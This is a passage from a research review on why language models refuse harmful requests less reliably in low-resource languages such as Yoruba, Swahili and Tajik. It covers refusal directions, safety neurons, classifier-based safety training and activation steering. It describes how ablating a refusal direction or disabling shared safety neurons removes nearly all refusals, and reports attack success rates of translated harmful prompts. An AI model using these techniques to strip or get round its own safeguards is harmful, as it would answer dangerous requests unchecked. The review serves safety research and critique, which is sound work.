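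The correlation was 0.73 for mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 for the two BLOOM models and 0.78 for Llama 2. Retrieval therefore accounts for between 35% and 61% of the variation between languages (the square of each correlation). In mGPT, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, French, German, Dutch and Swedish had the best retrieval and the largest reductions. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least.

Those four were also the languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. This is consistent with the idea that more text leads to a closer match with English, which in turn leads to more transfer. But the languages at the top are also related to English and share its alphabet, and 17 languages are too few to separate the effect of the amount of text from that of similarity to English.

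### The refusal direction

The equivalent evidence for refusal comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*; they are not the team that made XSafety. They built on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's hidden states governs refusal in English. To find the direction, researchers give the model a set H of harmful prompts and a set B of harmless ones, and record the hidden state x(t) for each prompt t at a chosen layer and position. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

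r = (1/|H|) Σ_{t∈H} x(t) − (1/|B|) Σ_{t∈B} x(t)

where |H| and |B| are the numbers of prompts. This is the difference-in-means method. Averaging over many prompts largely cancels the features of individual requests and leaves what the harmful ones have in common. Wang and colleagues used only harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse, so r reflects the preparation of a refusal as well as the recognition of harm. They note that other researchers have found separate representations of the two.

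For the multilingual test, they created PolyRefuse by machine-translating established English sets of harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages. Each of the 14 languages, including English, has 572 harmful test prompts. They translated the models' answers back into English and used an automatic classifier, WildGuard, to judge whether each was a refusal. The table shows compliance rates for six of the languages before any change to the models.

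| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Yoruba is far apart from the rest. Wang and colleagues call it "safety-misaligned" and the languages with steady refusals "safety-aligned".

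### Removal and addition as causal tests

Researchers intervene on the hidden states to test whether a pattern causes refusal or only accompanies it. If refusal disappears when they remove the part of the hidden state that lies along r, and appears more often when they add r, then r has a causal role. In the multilingual version of the test, they derive r from prompts in one language and observe the effect on refusal in another.

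When Wang and colleagues cancelled the English direction, compliance rose sharply in all the safety-aligned languages and in every model. Cancelling directions from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% across these languages. Adding the English, German or Thai direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. Compliance in Yoruba also changed, but less completely. In Gemma, it rose from about 57% to 87% when the English direction was cancelled and fell to 28% when it was added.

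A model with separate refusal mechanisms for German and Thai would have kept refusing in Thai after losing the German direction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the languages in which the model refuses reliably share a refusal mechanism. It is weaker evidence about how that shared mechanism arose. All the models were finished chat models, and their developers may have included Thai or Korean refusals in the safety training. Refusal learned in English could have spread to those languages, or training in several languages could have produced a single mechanism.

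The refusal direction has to come from a language in which the model already refuses. Wang and colleagues found that directions from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly, and *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports the same for Bashkir and Tajik.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, found mechanisms shared across languages at a finer scale, that of individual neurons. They identified neurons that contribute to refusals but not to ordinary answers, traced the connections between those neurons in neighbouring layers, and compared English with nine other languages. To test the connections that a language shared with English, they set the neurons involved to their average activity on harmless prompts. In Qwen3 8B, this raised the attack success rate on a set of translated harmful requests from 32.5% to 91.7%, while doing the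 same to an equal number of random connections left it almost unchanged at 32.3%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 31.4% to 52.7%. Languages that shared more connections with English were also safer before the intervention.

In Qwen3, disabling all of a language's safety connections raised the rate only to 82.7%, less than disabling just the subset it shares with English. Disabling the full set should have at least as large an effect, so the method probably doesn't isolate these connections cleanly, although the difference from disabling random connections is too large to dismiss.

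### Why Yoruba still fails

If the refusal direction is universal, something else must explain why models answer most harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal directions of different languages are roughly parallel, but the two kinds of prompt lie closer together along them in languages other than English. A harmful Yoruba prompt may therefore not lie far enough towards the harmful side to trigger a refusal. In their plots, the harmful prompts that a model answered lay between the harmless prompts and the harmful prompts it refused.

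They quantified separation with the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well points fall into groups. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other group. The score of the point is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

It approaches 1 when a point is much closer to its own group than to any other, is about 0 when the groups overlap, and is negative when the point is closer to another group. The score of a grouping is the average over all points.

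| Silhouette score, harmful and harmless prompts | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest separation score in every model, as the account predicts. But in Llama and Qwen, the two models that comply most in Yoruba, Yoruba scores higher than German, Thai or Chinese. Only Gemma's scores follow the expected order. Wang and colleagues argue that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group lies close to the harmless one. That may be right, but then the score can't explain why Llama refuses in German and complies in Yoruba.

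Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, propose a different explanation. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They then computed a single direction v from the high-resource languages and scored each prompt's harmfulness as h · v, where h is the prompt's hidden state. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, often even in languages where the model seldom refused.

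Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages still score higher than harmless ones, but their scores are shifted downwards and often fall below the range in which the model refuses. They corrected the shift with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, without changing the model's weights. They set a new threshold for each language, then strengthened the direction for prompts above it and removed it for prompts below. The gap between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, averaged over the low-resource languages, rose from about 34 points to 54.5.

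This favours the idea that the models detect harm in these languages but fail to act on it. But the correction did not always work. Qwen still answered some harmful prompts, and the new threshold had correctly flagged two thirds of them. Without the correction, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, which also fits Wang and colleagues' account better. The level of Yoruba refusal is uncertain. Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma failed to refuse 33.4% of the harmful prompts, compared with 56.6% in the earlier study. The two teams used different automatic judges, and Aziz and colleagues' judge tends to label responses as refusals when they are not.

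Both teams also drew their harmful prompts from English collections about weapons, fraud or hacking, and their harmless prompts from separate English collections of everyday tasks. A model could separate them in Yoruba by recognising a few alarming words. AfriGuard's matched prompts, which differ only in intent, would be a harder test.

### Safety training at the semantic bottleneck

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA* (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment), turned the idea of a common core into a training method. They argue that ordinary safety training generalises badly beyond the languages in its data because it works on the text a model produces, where languages are far apart. Their method instead works on an intermediate layer, where they expect meaning to matter more than language.

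The first step is to find that layer. Yang and colleagues put the same queries to the model in several languages, recorded the hidden states at each layer and grouped them in two ways. One grouping puts all the sentences of a language together. The other puts all the versions of a query together, whatever their language. They computed the silhouette score S of both groupings at every layer l and chose the layer

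l* = argmax_l [ S_l(query) − S_l(language) ]

which is the layer where grouping by meaning exceeds grouping by language by the most. They call it the semantic bottleneck. In the early layers, sentences cluster by language. In the middle, a harmful question in Swahili lies closer to its English translation than to other Swahili sentences. Towards the end the languages separate again as the model prepares its answer. The bottleneck was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. In all seven models that they list, it fell between 44% and 68% of the way through.

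The second step adds a small classifier that reads the hidden state at the bottleneck and estimates the probability p that the request is malicious. Yang and colleagues froze the main model and trained the classifier on labelled requests to lower

−[ m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p) ]

where m is 1 for a malicious request and 0 for a benign one. The classifier has less than 0.3% as many weights as the model. Its training data were in English, Chinese and Korean only, so it can recognise a malicious request in Swahili only if the bottleneck places the request near its equivalents in those three languages.

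In the third step, they fine-tuned the main model to use the classifier's output. When the classifier flags a request, the system inserts a short English note before the answer, stating that the query is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. The model learns to answer with this note in its context, again from English, Chinese and Korean examples. Yang and colleagues normally used KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable rather than from pairs. Two other training objectives gave similar results.

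The note makes the main model's task easier, because the model receives an English instruction to refuse and no longer has to infer from the Swahili alone that it should. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether the hidden states contain the information needed to refuse than of whether the model's own refusals generalize.

### Results in Swahili and Bengali

Yang and colleagues compared their method with six ordinary ones that used the same three training languages, including MPO, which was designed for multilingual safety. They tested on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, and on a translated version of HarmBench, a harder English set. The table shows attack success rates in the two languages where the models were weakest, neither of which was in the training data.

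| Model and test | Language | Before training | Six ordinary methods | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiJail | Swahili | 56% | 44–57% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiJail | Bengali | 27% | 11–19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | Swahili | 86% | 56–79% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | Bengali | 52% | 14–38% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | Swahili | 46% | 19–38% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | Bengali | 39% | 9–17% | 5% |
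| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | Swahili | 58% | 23–45% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | Bengali | 65% | 15–31% | 17% |

The most striking result is for Qwen in Swahili. On MultiJail, the ordinary methods brought Qwen's rates in English, Chinese and Korean close to zero but barely changed its Swahili rate, while LASA cut the Swahili rate by about three quarters. The safety training included no Swahili, so the improvement must have relied on a representation that the model already had.

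The rest of the table is less one-sided. On HarmBench in Bengali, the best ordinary method did as well as LASA in both models. The rates move in steps of about one point, which implies roughly 100 prompts per language, so differences of two or three points are too small to be meaningful. Ordinary training also transferred better in Llama than in Qwen. KTO alone cut Llama's Swahili rate on MultiJail from 46% to 19% but left Qwen's at 57%. Since the safety data were the same, the two models must have differed before the training.

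Yang and colleagues also moved the classifier to other layers of Llama, and the results further support this view. Performance worsened as the classifier moved from the bottleneck towards either end of the model. The average attack success rate was 8.0% at the last layer, compared with 2.8% at the bottleneck and 4.4% for KTO with no classifier.

The figures depend on GPT-4o's judgments. In a manual check of 200 answers, GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% in Swahili, the language of the main result. An error rate of that size could move the 13% figure by several points in either direction, but it could hardly produce the gap between 13% and 44%.

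Yang and colleagues also checked that the models kept their general abilities in knowledge, conversation and mathematics. Those tests don't measure over-refusal, which is the obvious risk when a system inserts an instruction to refuse each time a classifier fires. If the classifier flagged too many Swahili prompts, the attack success rate would fall and the system would appear to have improved.

### How recognition depends on general ability

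Yang and colleagues expected their classifier to work only in languages that the model understands. To test this they used the Qwen2.5 series, whose models differ in size and in their command of Swahili. They measured command of the language with a translation of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, and compared it with the classifier's accuracy on Swahili requests. The results closely followed the curve

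A_safety = c (1 − a e^(−b·A_MMLU))

where A_safety is the classifier's accuracy and A_MMLU the exam score. The constant c is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, a sets how far below the ceiling the curve starts, and b sets how fast it rises. The slope shrinks steadily as the exam score goes up. At the low end, a little more Swahili brings much better recognition of harm. Near the ceiling it brings almost none.

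The fit has an R² of 0.988, so the curve accounts for nearly all of the variation. But Yang and colleagues list six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and a curve with three adjustable constants can pass close to six points fairly easily. For Thai, and for the newer Qwen3 series, the average R² was about 0.90. Larger models are also better at most things, so size could raise both scores without one causing the other. The exam scores look noisy, because Qwen2.5 7B gained almost ten points on the multilingual exam after LASA training, and safety training has no obvious way to cause that.

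Still, a curve of this shape would fit the idea, suggested by Llama 2's results in Chinese, that pretraining text matters mainly up to a threshold. If recognition levels off early, a language needs enough text to reach the flat part of the curve and gains little from more.

### Limits of the shared core

The results on toxic text may not carry over to refusal. Li and colleagues only had to suppress neurons that produce offensive words, but to refuse, a model has to recognise the purpose of a request and give a different kind of answer. A request for help with a fraud may contain no offensive words. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier findings that English safety training did little against harmful requests in other languages, including an English-only experiment by Shen and colleagues that also used Llama 2 7B. The two experiments differ in language as well as task, since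 the 17 languages in the toxicity study were all high- or mid-resource because the automatic scorer doesn't support low-resource ones.

The low-resource languages in these experiments are also relatively well supplied with data. Swahili and Yoruba are both in class 2 of the system by Joshi and colleagues, above 2,413 languages with less data. Javanese, the third low-resource language in the LASA study, was not a real test on MultiJail, because both models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of the Javanese prompts before any training. Wang and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

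It is also unclear how much understanding a model needs to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues gave their three models a multilingual version of MMLU in four of the low-resource languages. Gemma scored 23% in both Amharic and Yoruba, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But it refused 73% of harmful prompts in Amharic and 67% in Yoruba. Answering exam questions in law or chemistry takes more understanding than noticing a dangerous request, and the test may understate Gemma's abilities. Still, since Gemma did no better than chance on the exam, a few familiar words may be enough to trigger its refusals.

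LASA depends on pretraining by design. Yang and colleagues claim that safety will generalise only if the base model understands the language well enough, and their curve predicts poor recognition in languages it doesn't understand well. They found a similar limit with requests in emoji. LASA cut the attack success rate from 29% to 3% when the emoji closely matched the words of a harmful request, but only from 33% to 11% when the meaning was indirect, while an ordinary method reached 4%. Harmful requests wrapped in a proverb or a folk tale, like some that Faruna wrote in Yoruba and Hausa, might cause the same difficulty.

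All seven models in the bottleneck measurements had instruction training as well as pretraining, so those measurements alone can't show that pretraining created the shared layer. The neurons that Li and colleagues found in mGPT before DPO are better evidence that it did, but only for toxic text.

The two accounts of the gap therefore disagree more about languages such as Igbo than about Kamba. Llama 2 could barely process Kamba, whereas GPT-4 could process most harmful requests in Igbo and answered many of them. If shared meaning is enough, better safety training in English and other high-resource languages should remove most of those harmful answers without more Igbo text.

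## The view that cross-lingual safety is mostly superficial

English safety training may barely transfer to low-resource languages. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states that harmful prompts produce in English and in four African languages. In most cases, less than a tenth of the English refusal signal remained in the African languages. They conclude that multilingual safety is superficial and that, at least for these languages, models have no universal representation of harm. If they are right, training a model to refuse more firmly in English would do little to make it refuse harmful requests in Hausa. When it does refuse in Hausa, it may be for another reason, such as failing to recognise the language.

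### Literal and culturally adapted prompts

Most multilingual safety tests use translated English prompts, which may not resemble how people in Ghana or Ethiopia would phrase a harmful request. To compare the two, Oppong and colleagues built LoDNA from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a safe model should not simply answer. They used Google Translate to translate the questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers on the team corrected the output to give a literal version of each prompt. The same speakers then rewrote the prompts as someone in their community might phrase them, keeping the harmful intent.

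Some of the rewriting is slight. In a pair of Swahili requests for help opening a fake bank account, the only change is from *bandia* to *feki*, both of which mean "fake". In another pair, "goods that were stolen" becomes "goods of theft". These examples test natural wording more than the metaphors and coded language that Oppong and colleagues cite as their motivation.

### How much of the English signal remains

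The team gave the prompts to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They derived an English refusal direction r_en by the difference-in-means method. For each African language ℓ they computed the equivalent difference r_ℓ between the averages for its own harmful and harmless prompts. The retained component is

100 × (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

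The measure is 100% if harmful content shifts the hidden state as far along the English direction as it does in English, 0 if the shift is at right angles to that direction, and negative if it points the other way. For literal Swahili prompts in Llama, the Swahili and English products are 4.73 and 17.32, which gives 27.3%. The Swahili shift is about 59% as long as the English one, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.46, so multiplying the two also gives 27%.

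| Retained component, literal / adapted prompts | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Eleven of the twelve pairs of language and model are below 10%, and half of the literal values are negative. Cultural adaptation changes the figure by at most about 3 points and sometimes raises it. Swahili in Llama is the one clear exception. Native speakers who read the models' answers also judged Llama's refusals better in Swahili than in the other African languages.

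Oppong and colleagues included a fourth model, AfriqueQwen-8B, which has continued pretraining on African languages and no safety training. They used it only for two-dimensional plots of the hidden states and a reading of sample answers. In the plots, its African-language prompts mostly formed their own clusters, away from the harmful English prompts, as in the other models. The readers found that it understood Hausa and Swahili better than Twi and Amharic, and that it often answered harmful questions even in English. The study didn't measure a retained component for AfriqueQwen, so the results can't show whether added African-language text strengthens the refusal signal relative to Qwen2.5.

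### Problems with the comparison

The study is observational. Oppong and colleagues did not alter hidden states to test the effect on refusal, and they decline to draw causal conclusions. Their figures describe where harmful prompts lie inside a model, which may or may not determine how the model answers them.

The harmless prompts are a more serious problem because their source varied by language. The English ones came from a public prompt-safety dataset, the Hausa and Swahili ones from a multilingual collection of instructions, and the Twi ones from a corpus of parallel English and Twi text. Subtracting their average from that of the harmful questions therefore captures differences in topic, length and type of text as well as harm. If those differences vary by language, the resulting directions will differ too, even in a model that represents harm the same way in every language.

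The figures for Twi suggest that something like this happened. Qwen retained more of the English signal in Twi than in any other African language, yet its comprehension of Twi was so poor that it misidentified two of the published prompts as Wolof and replied in French. A measure of how well safety transfers should not be highest where comprehension is so weak.

A control language would have helped. Thai could have served, since Llama 3.1 8B refused about nine in ten harmful Thai prompts in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Oppong and colleagues say that no suitable control exists for models of this size because developers have not trained them for safety in African languages, but the control does not have to be an African language. Values under 10% would look like a real failure if Thai had retained 60% of the English signal by this method, but the measure would be uninformative if Thai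 had also retained only 8%.

Oppong and colleagues also report that the literal and adapted directions within a language are almost identical, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. They take this as a sign that the models encode the harmful concepts but fail to connect them to refusal. But both directions start from the average of the harmless prompts. Two arrows of length 10 that start from the same point and end 1 unit apart have a cosine of 0.995, whatever they represent. If the harmful questions differ from the harmless text in genre, that difference alone could produce the high cosines, especially when the literal and adapted versions share most of their words.

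### Refusal phrases and actual answers

To connect these measurements to behaviour, Oppong and colleagues computed the probability that a model would begin its answer with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili *Samahani*. The probability averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for adapted ones. They infer that the models fail to begin a refusal more than 98.8% of the time.

That inference is too strong. They give no English figure for comparison, and many Do-Not-Answer questions call for something other than an apology. When asked whether American Indians are genetically less capable, Llama rejected the premise in English without any stock phrase. The Swahili probability is especially hard to accept as a refusal rate because it averages 0.22% for literal prompts, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili prompts and Qwen2.5 7B refused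 22.9%. The prompts were different, but a gap that large suggests most refusals used other words.

The sample answers are better evidence that the models' safety is shallow, though they often point to poor comprehension. Qwen's French replies to Twi prompts were harmless because they only asked the user to rephrase. When an adapted Swahili prompt asked for a buyer for stolen goods, Mistral began by promising to find one. Oppong and colleagues cite this answer as proof that the model understood the request and failed only to refuse, but according to the note beneath the example, it had a limited understanding of that prompt and did not understand the literal version at all.

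### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova used interventions, which can test causes, and included two languages with less data than Yoruba. She machine-translated PolyRefuse, the prompts that Wang and colleagues had used, into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and gave them to Qwen2.5 14B. Belarusian is in class 3 of Joshi and colleagues' system, and Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and is least sure of the Bashkir.

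The model complied with 4.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These rates count every reply that was not a refusal, so they overstate the harm. The automatic judge classified only 16% of the Belarusian replies as harmful.

Ivanova then derived a refusal direction from each of four languages and removed it while the model answered prompts in all four. The table gives the resulting compliance rates.

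| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Removing either the English or the Belarusian refusal direction eliminated nearly all refusal in both languages. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on refusal in English. Ivanova concludes that the universality of refusal directions is a matter of degree, since even Belarusian, where refusal is only fairly reliable, yields a direction that works in other languages.

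### The normalised effect and its limits

Raw rates make it hard to compare languages, because a model that already complies with 92% of Tajik prompts can rise by only 8 points. Ivanova therefore divides each change by the room that was left for it:

Δ = (c_post − c_base) / (1 − c_base)

where c_base is the compliance rate before the direction is removed and c_post the rate afterwards. A Δ of 1 means that all remaining refusals disappeared, and 0 means no change. When she removed the Tajik direction, compliance on Belarusian prompts rose from 0.247 to 0.719, so

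Δ = (0.719 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.472 / 0.753 ≈ 0.63

The same direction has a Δ of about 0.30 on English. Ivanova describes the directions from Bashkir and Tajik as having little to no effect on any language, but the Tajik direction eliminates 63% of refusals in Belarusian. Her description better fits the Bashkir direction, whose values are 0.01 on English and 0.25 on Belarusian.

Δ becomes unstable when compliance has little room to rise. One extra percentage point of compliance raises Δ by about 0.01 for English prompts and by 0.125 for Tajik ones. After Ivanova removed the Tajik direction, compliance on Tajik prompts was 92.0% (95% confidence interval 89.9% to 94.1%). Even if the starting rate were known exactly, Δ could lie anywhere between −0.26 and 0.26. Her figure of 0.00 is therefore weak evidence that the direction has no effect on Tajik prompts.

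The most extreme value, −1.30, is for the Bashkir direction on Bashkir prompts. Removing this supposed refusal direction lowered compliance from 87.9% to 72.2%, a far larger drop than sampling error would explain. Because the model refused more without it, the direction does not represent a tendency to refuse.

The method may be unable to find a good direction in such languages. It relies on harmful prompts that the model is inclined to refuse, and a model that refuses 8% of Tajik prompts provides few of them. Including the other prompts would not help, because the average would then mostly reflect requests that the model was about to answer.

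The alignment between languages also depends on the layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted her directions, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one. Bashkir's alignment with English peaked at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at around layers 20 to 25. A low reading at one layer can therefore miss a signal present at another, which is a further reason for caution about the retained components, all measured at layer 16.

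### How both findings can hold

The universality result and the sceptical results mostly concern different questions. Wang and colleagues altered the refusal mechanism and observed the effects in other languages, whereas Oppong and colleagues observed, without intervening, where harmful prompts fall. A model could have one refusal mechanism for all languages while harmful prompts in Hausa or Tajik seldom activate it.

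Ivanova's interventions with the English direction support this. Removing it from Tajik prompts eliminated about 89% of the few remaining refusals. Adding it cut compliance from 92% to 43% in Tajik, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian. The model's English refusal mechanism can evidently produce refusals in Tajik, but ordinary Tajik requests don't activate it. These results don't show that the mechanism can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in these languages, because Ivanova reports no refusal rates for harmless prompts after adding the direction.

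The disagreement between Oppong and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues is sharper, because they studied the same versions of Llama and Qwen in Swahili and Amharic, and Aziz and colleagues could still separate harmful from harmless prompts. A small retained component is compatible with that result, within limits. The component measures the average shift relative to English, while separation depends on the shift relative to the spread of individual prompts. If the harmful and harmless averages lie 8 standard deviations apart in English, a language that keeps a fifth of that gap has averages 1.6 standard deviations apart. If both groups are normally distributed, a random harmful prompt will still score above a random harmless one 87% of the time.

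This can't explain the negative retained components that Oppong and colleagues report for Swahili in Qwen and Amharic in Llama, which mean that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones. The two studies used slightly different directions and layers, but the harmless prompts seem the more likely cause. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmful and harmless sets into every language, so any differences between the sources of the two sets were the same in each language. Their result deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether these models separate the two kinds of prompt.

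They also have some evidence on culturally specific harm. On IndoSafety, a benchmark that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, the unmodified models refused only 6% to 16% of harmful prompts, but a classifier reading their hidden states missed only about 5%. On prompts specific to the region, such as those about Indonesian religious tensions or separatism, it missed 2% to 3%. The classifier was weaker on indirect harms such as privacy leaks and misleading information. The harmless prompts again came from a separate collection, which makes them easier to distinguish from the harmful ones. Still, these results don't support the idea that local phrasing alone hides harm from a model.

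### Recognition and refusal as separate steps

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced where languages diverge in Sarvam-30B, an Indian model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The pairing makes this a stricter test than PolyRefuse.

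They first derived a harm direction for each language from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. At layer 11 of 19, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another. The English direction had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages. By Oppong and colleagues' formula, the Indian languages would retain roughly 53% to 60% of the English signal.

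Kompella and Mahajan then compared cases where the model refused with cases where it complied. The change that accompanied refusal was almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer and was largest at the end of the model. They infer that the model detects harm in the middle layers and produces the refusal later, through a separate process.

That later process is much less uniform across languages. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely associated with harmful prompts. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but only zero to two at the last layer. They found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful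 prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

Strengthening the recognition step could restore refusal. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 as the model generated each token made it refuse 65% of the harmful prompts that it had previously answered, compared with 4% of harmless prompts. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. Adding the harm direction for only one step did not make a refusal more likely at the output, so recognition seems to influence the answer gradually as the model writes it.

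The account may not extend to Twi or Bashkir. Sarvam's developers built the model for Indian languages, and its internal reasoning is mostly in English script even when the question is in Tamil. A model that doesn't reason this way might have a weaker link between recognising a harmful request in Tamil and refusing it.

A model does not always refuse a prompt even when the classifier flags it as harmful. In experiments by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B initially refused 4.4% of harmful Amharic prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones. With their correction, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen still failed to refuse many of these, amounting to 52.1% of all harmful prompts. In Gemma, by contrast, the classifier had missed the prompt in 94% of the remaining failures. Better recognition of harmful prompts would therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining failures, but Qwen also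 often fails to refuse prompts that have been flagged.

### Safety features tied to a language

The later stage may depend on language because some models mix information about safety with information about the language in use. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active components called features. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Vietnamese and Indonesian. In every layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one and the five that best identified the prompt's language.

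They call safety and language "entangled" when safety features and language features push the hidden state in similar directions, measured by cosine similarity. In the last third of the layers, the average similarity between harm and language features was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but 0.08 to 0.13 for most languages in Gemma. Safety features overlapped most between languages in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, while the features that best predicted whether the answer was safe appeared mainly in the late layers. This agrees with the finding in Sarvam that languages have more in common in how the model recognizes harm than in how it produces a refusal.

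Because of entanglement, a repair that borrows safety features from another language can make the model answer in the wrong language. In one experiment, Upadhyaya and Sikdar suppressed the features for harmless answers in Vietnamese and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The rate of harmful answers fell by 2 to 6 points in all three models. Llama and Gemma still wrote mostly in Vietnamese, but in Qwen, whose Vietnamese and Chinese features were very similar, the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points.

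English had the least in common with the other languages in the late layers of all three models. Despite the apparent conflict, this could be compatible with the universal refusal direction, because five features per language are a small sample of what a model uses, and a common direction can be the sum of many features that differ between languages. Gemma was the least entangled of the three models and also refused most reliably in the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested, at 70% compared with 33% for Llama and 29% for Qwen. With only three models, that may be a coincidence. None of the eight languages is as low-resource as Twi or Tajik, so the study doesn't show how entangled those are.

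### Restoring refusals from English activations

If low-resource prompts merely fail to trigger a working mechanism, activating it from outside should restore refusals while leaving harmless requests alone. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tried this in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, with Swahili and Arabic for comparison. He computed a direction v of length 1 from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts and adjusted the hidden state h at one layer while the model answered:

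h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v) v

When the hidden state's component along v is below a minimum level α, the rule raises it to α. It uses no examples in the target language and changes no weights. However, it does not test whether a request is harmful, so it also raises the component for harmless prompts when it is below α.

On Llama 3 8B, the method raised refusal of harmful prompts by about 80 percentage points in the four main languages, but the model also refused 98% to 100% of harmless prompts. Some of the published gains are impossible. Faruna reports that the model already refused 30% of harmful Igbo prompts, so that rate could rise by at most 70 points. Qwen2.5 7B gave more varied results at the strongest setting he tried.

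| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful prompts refused before | Harmful prompts refused after | Harmless prompts refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% |
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% |

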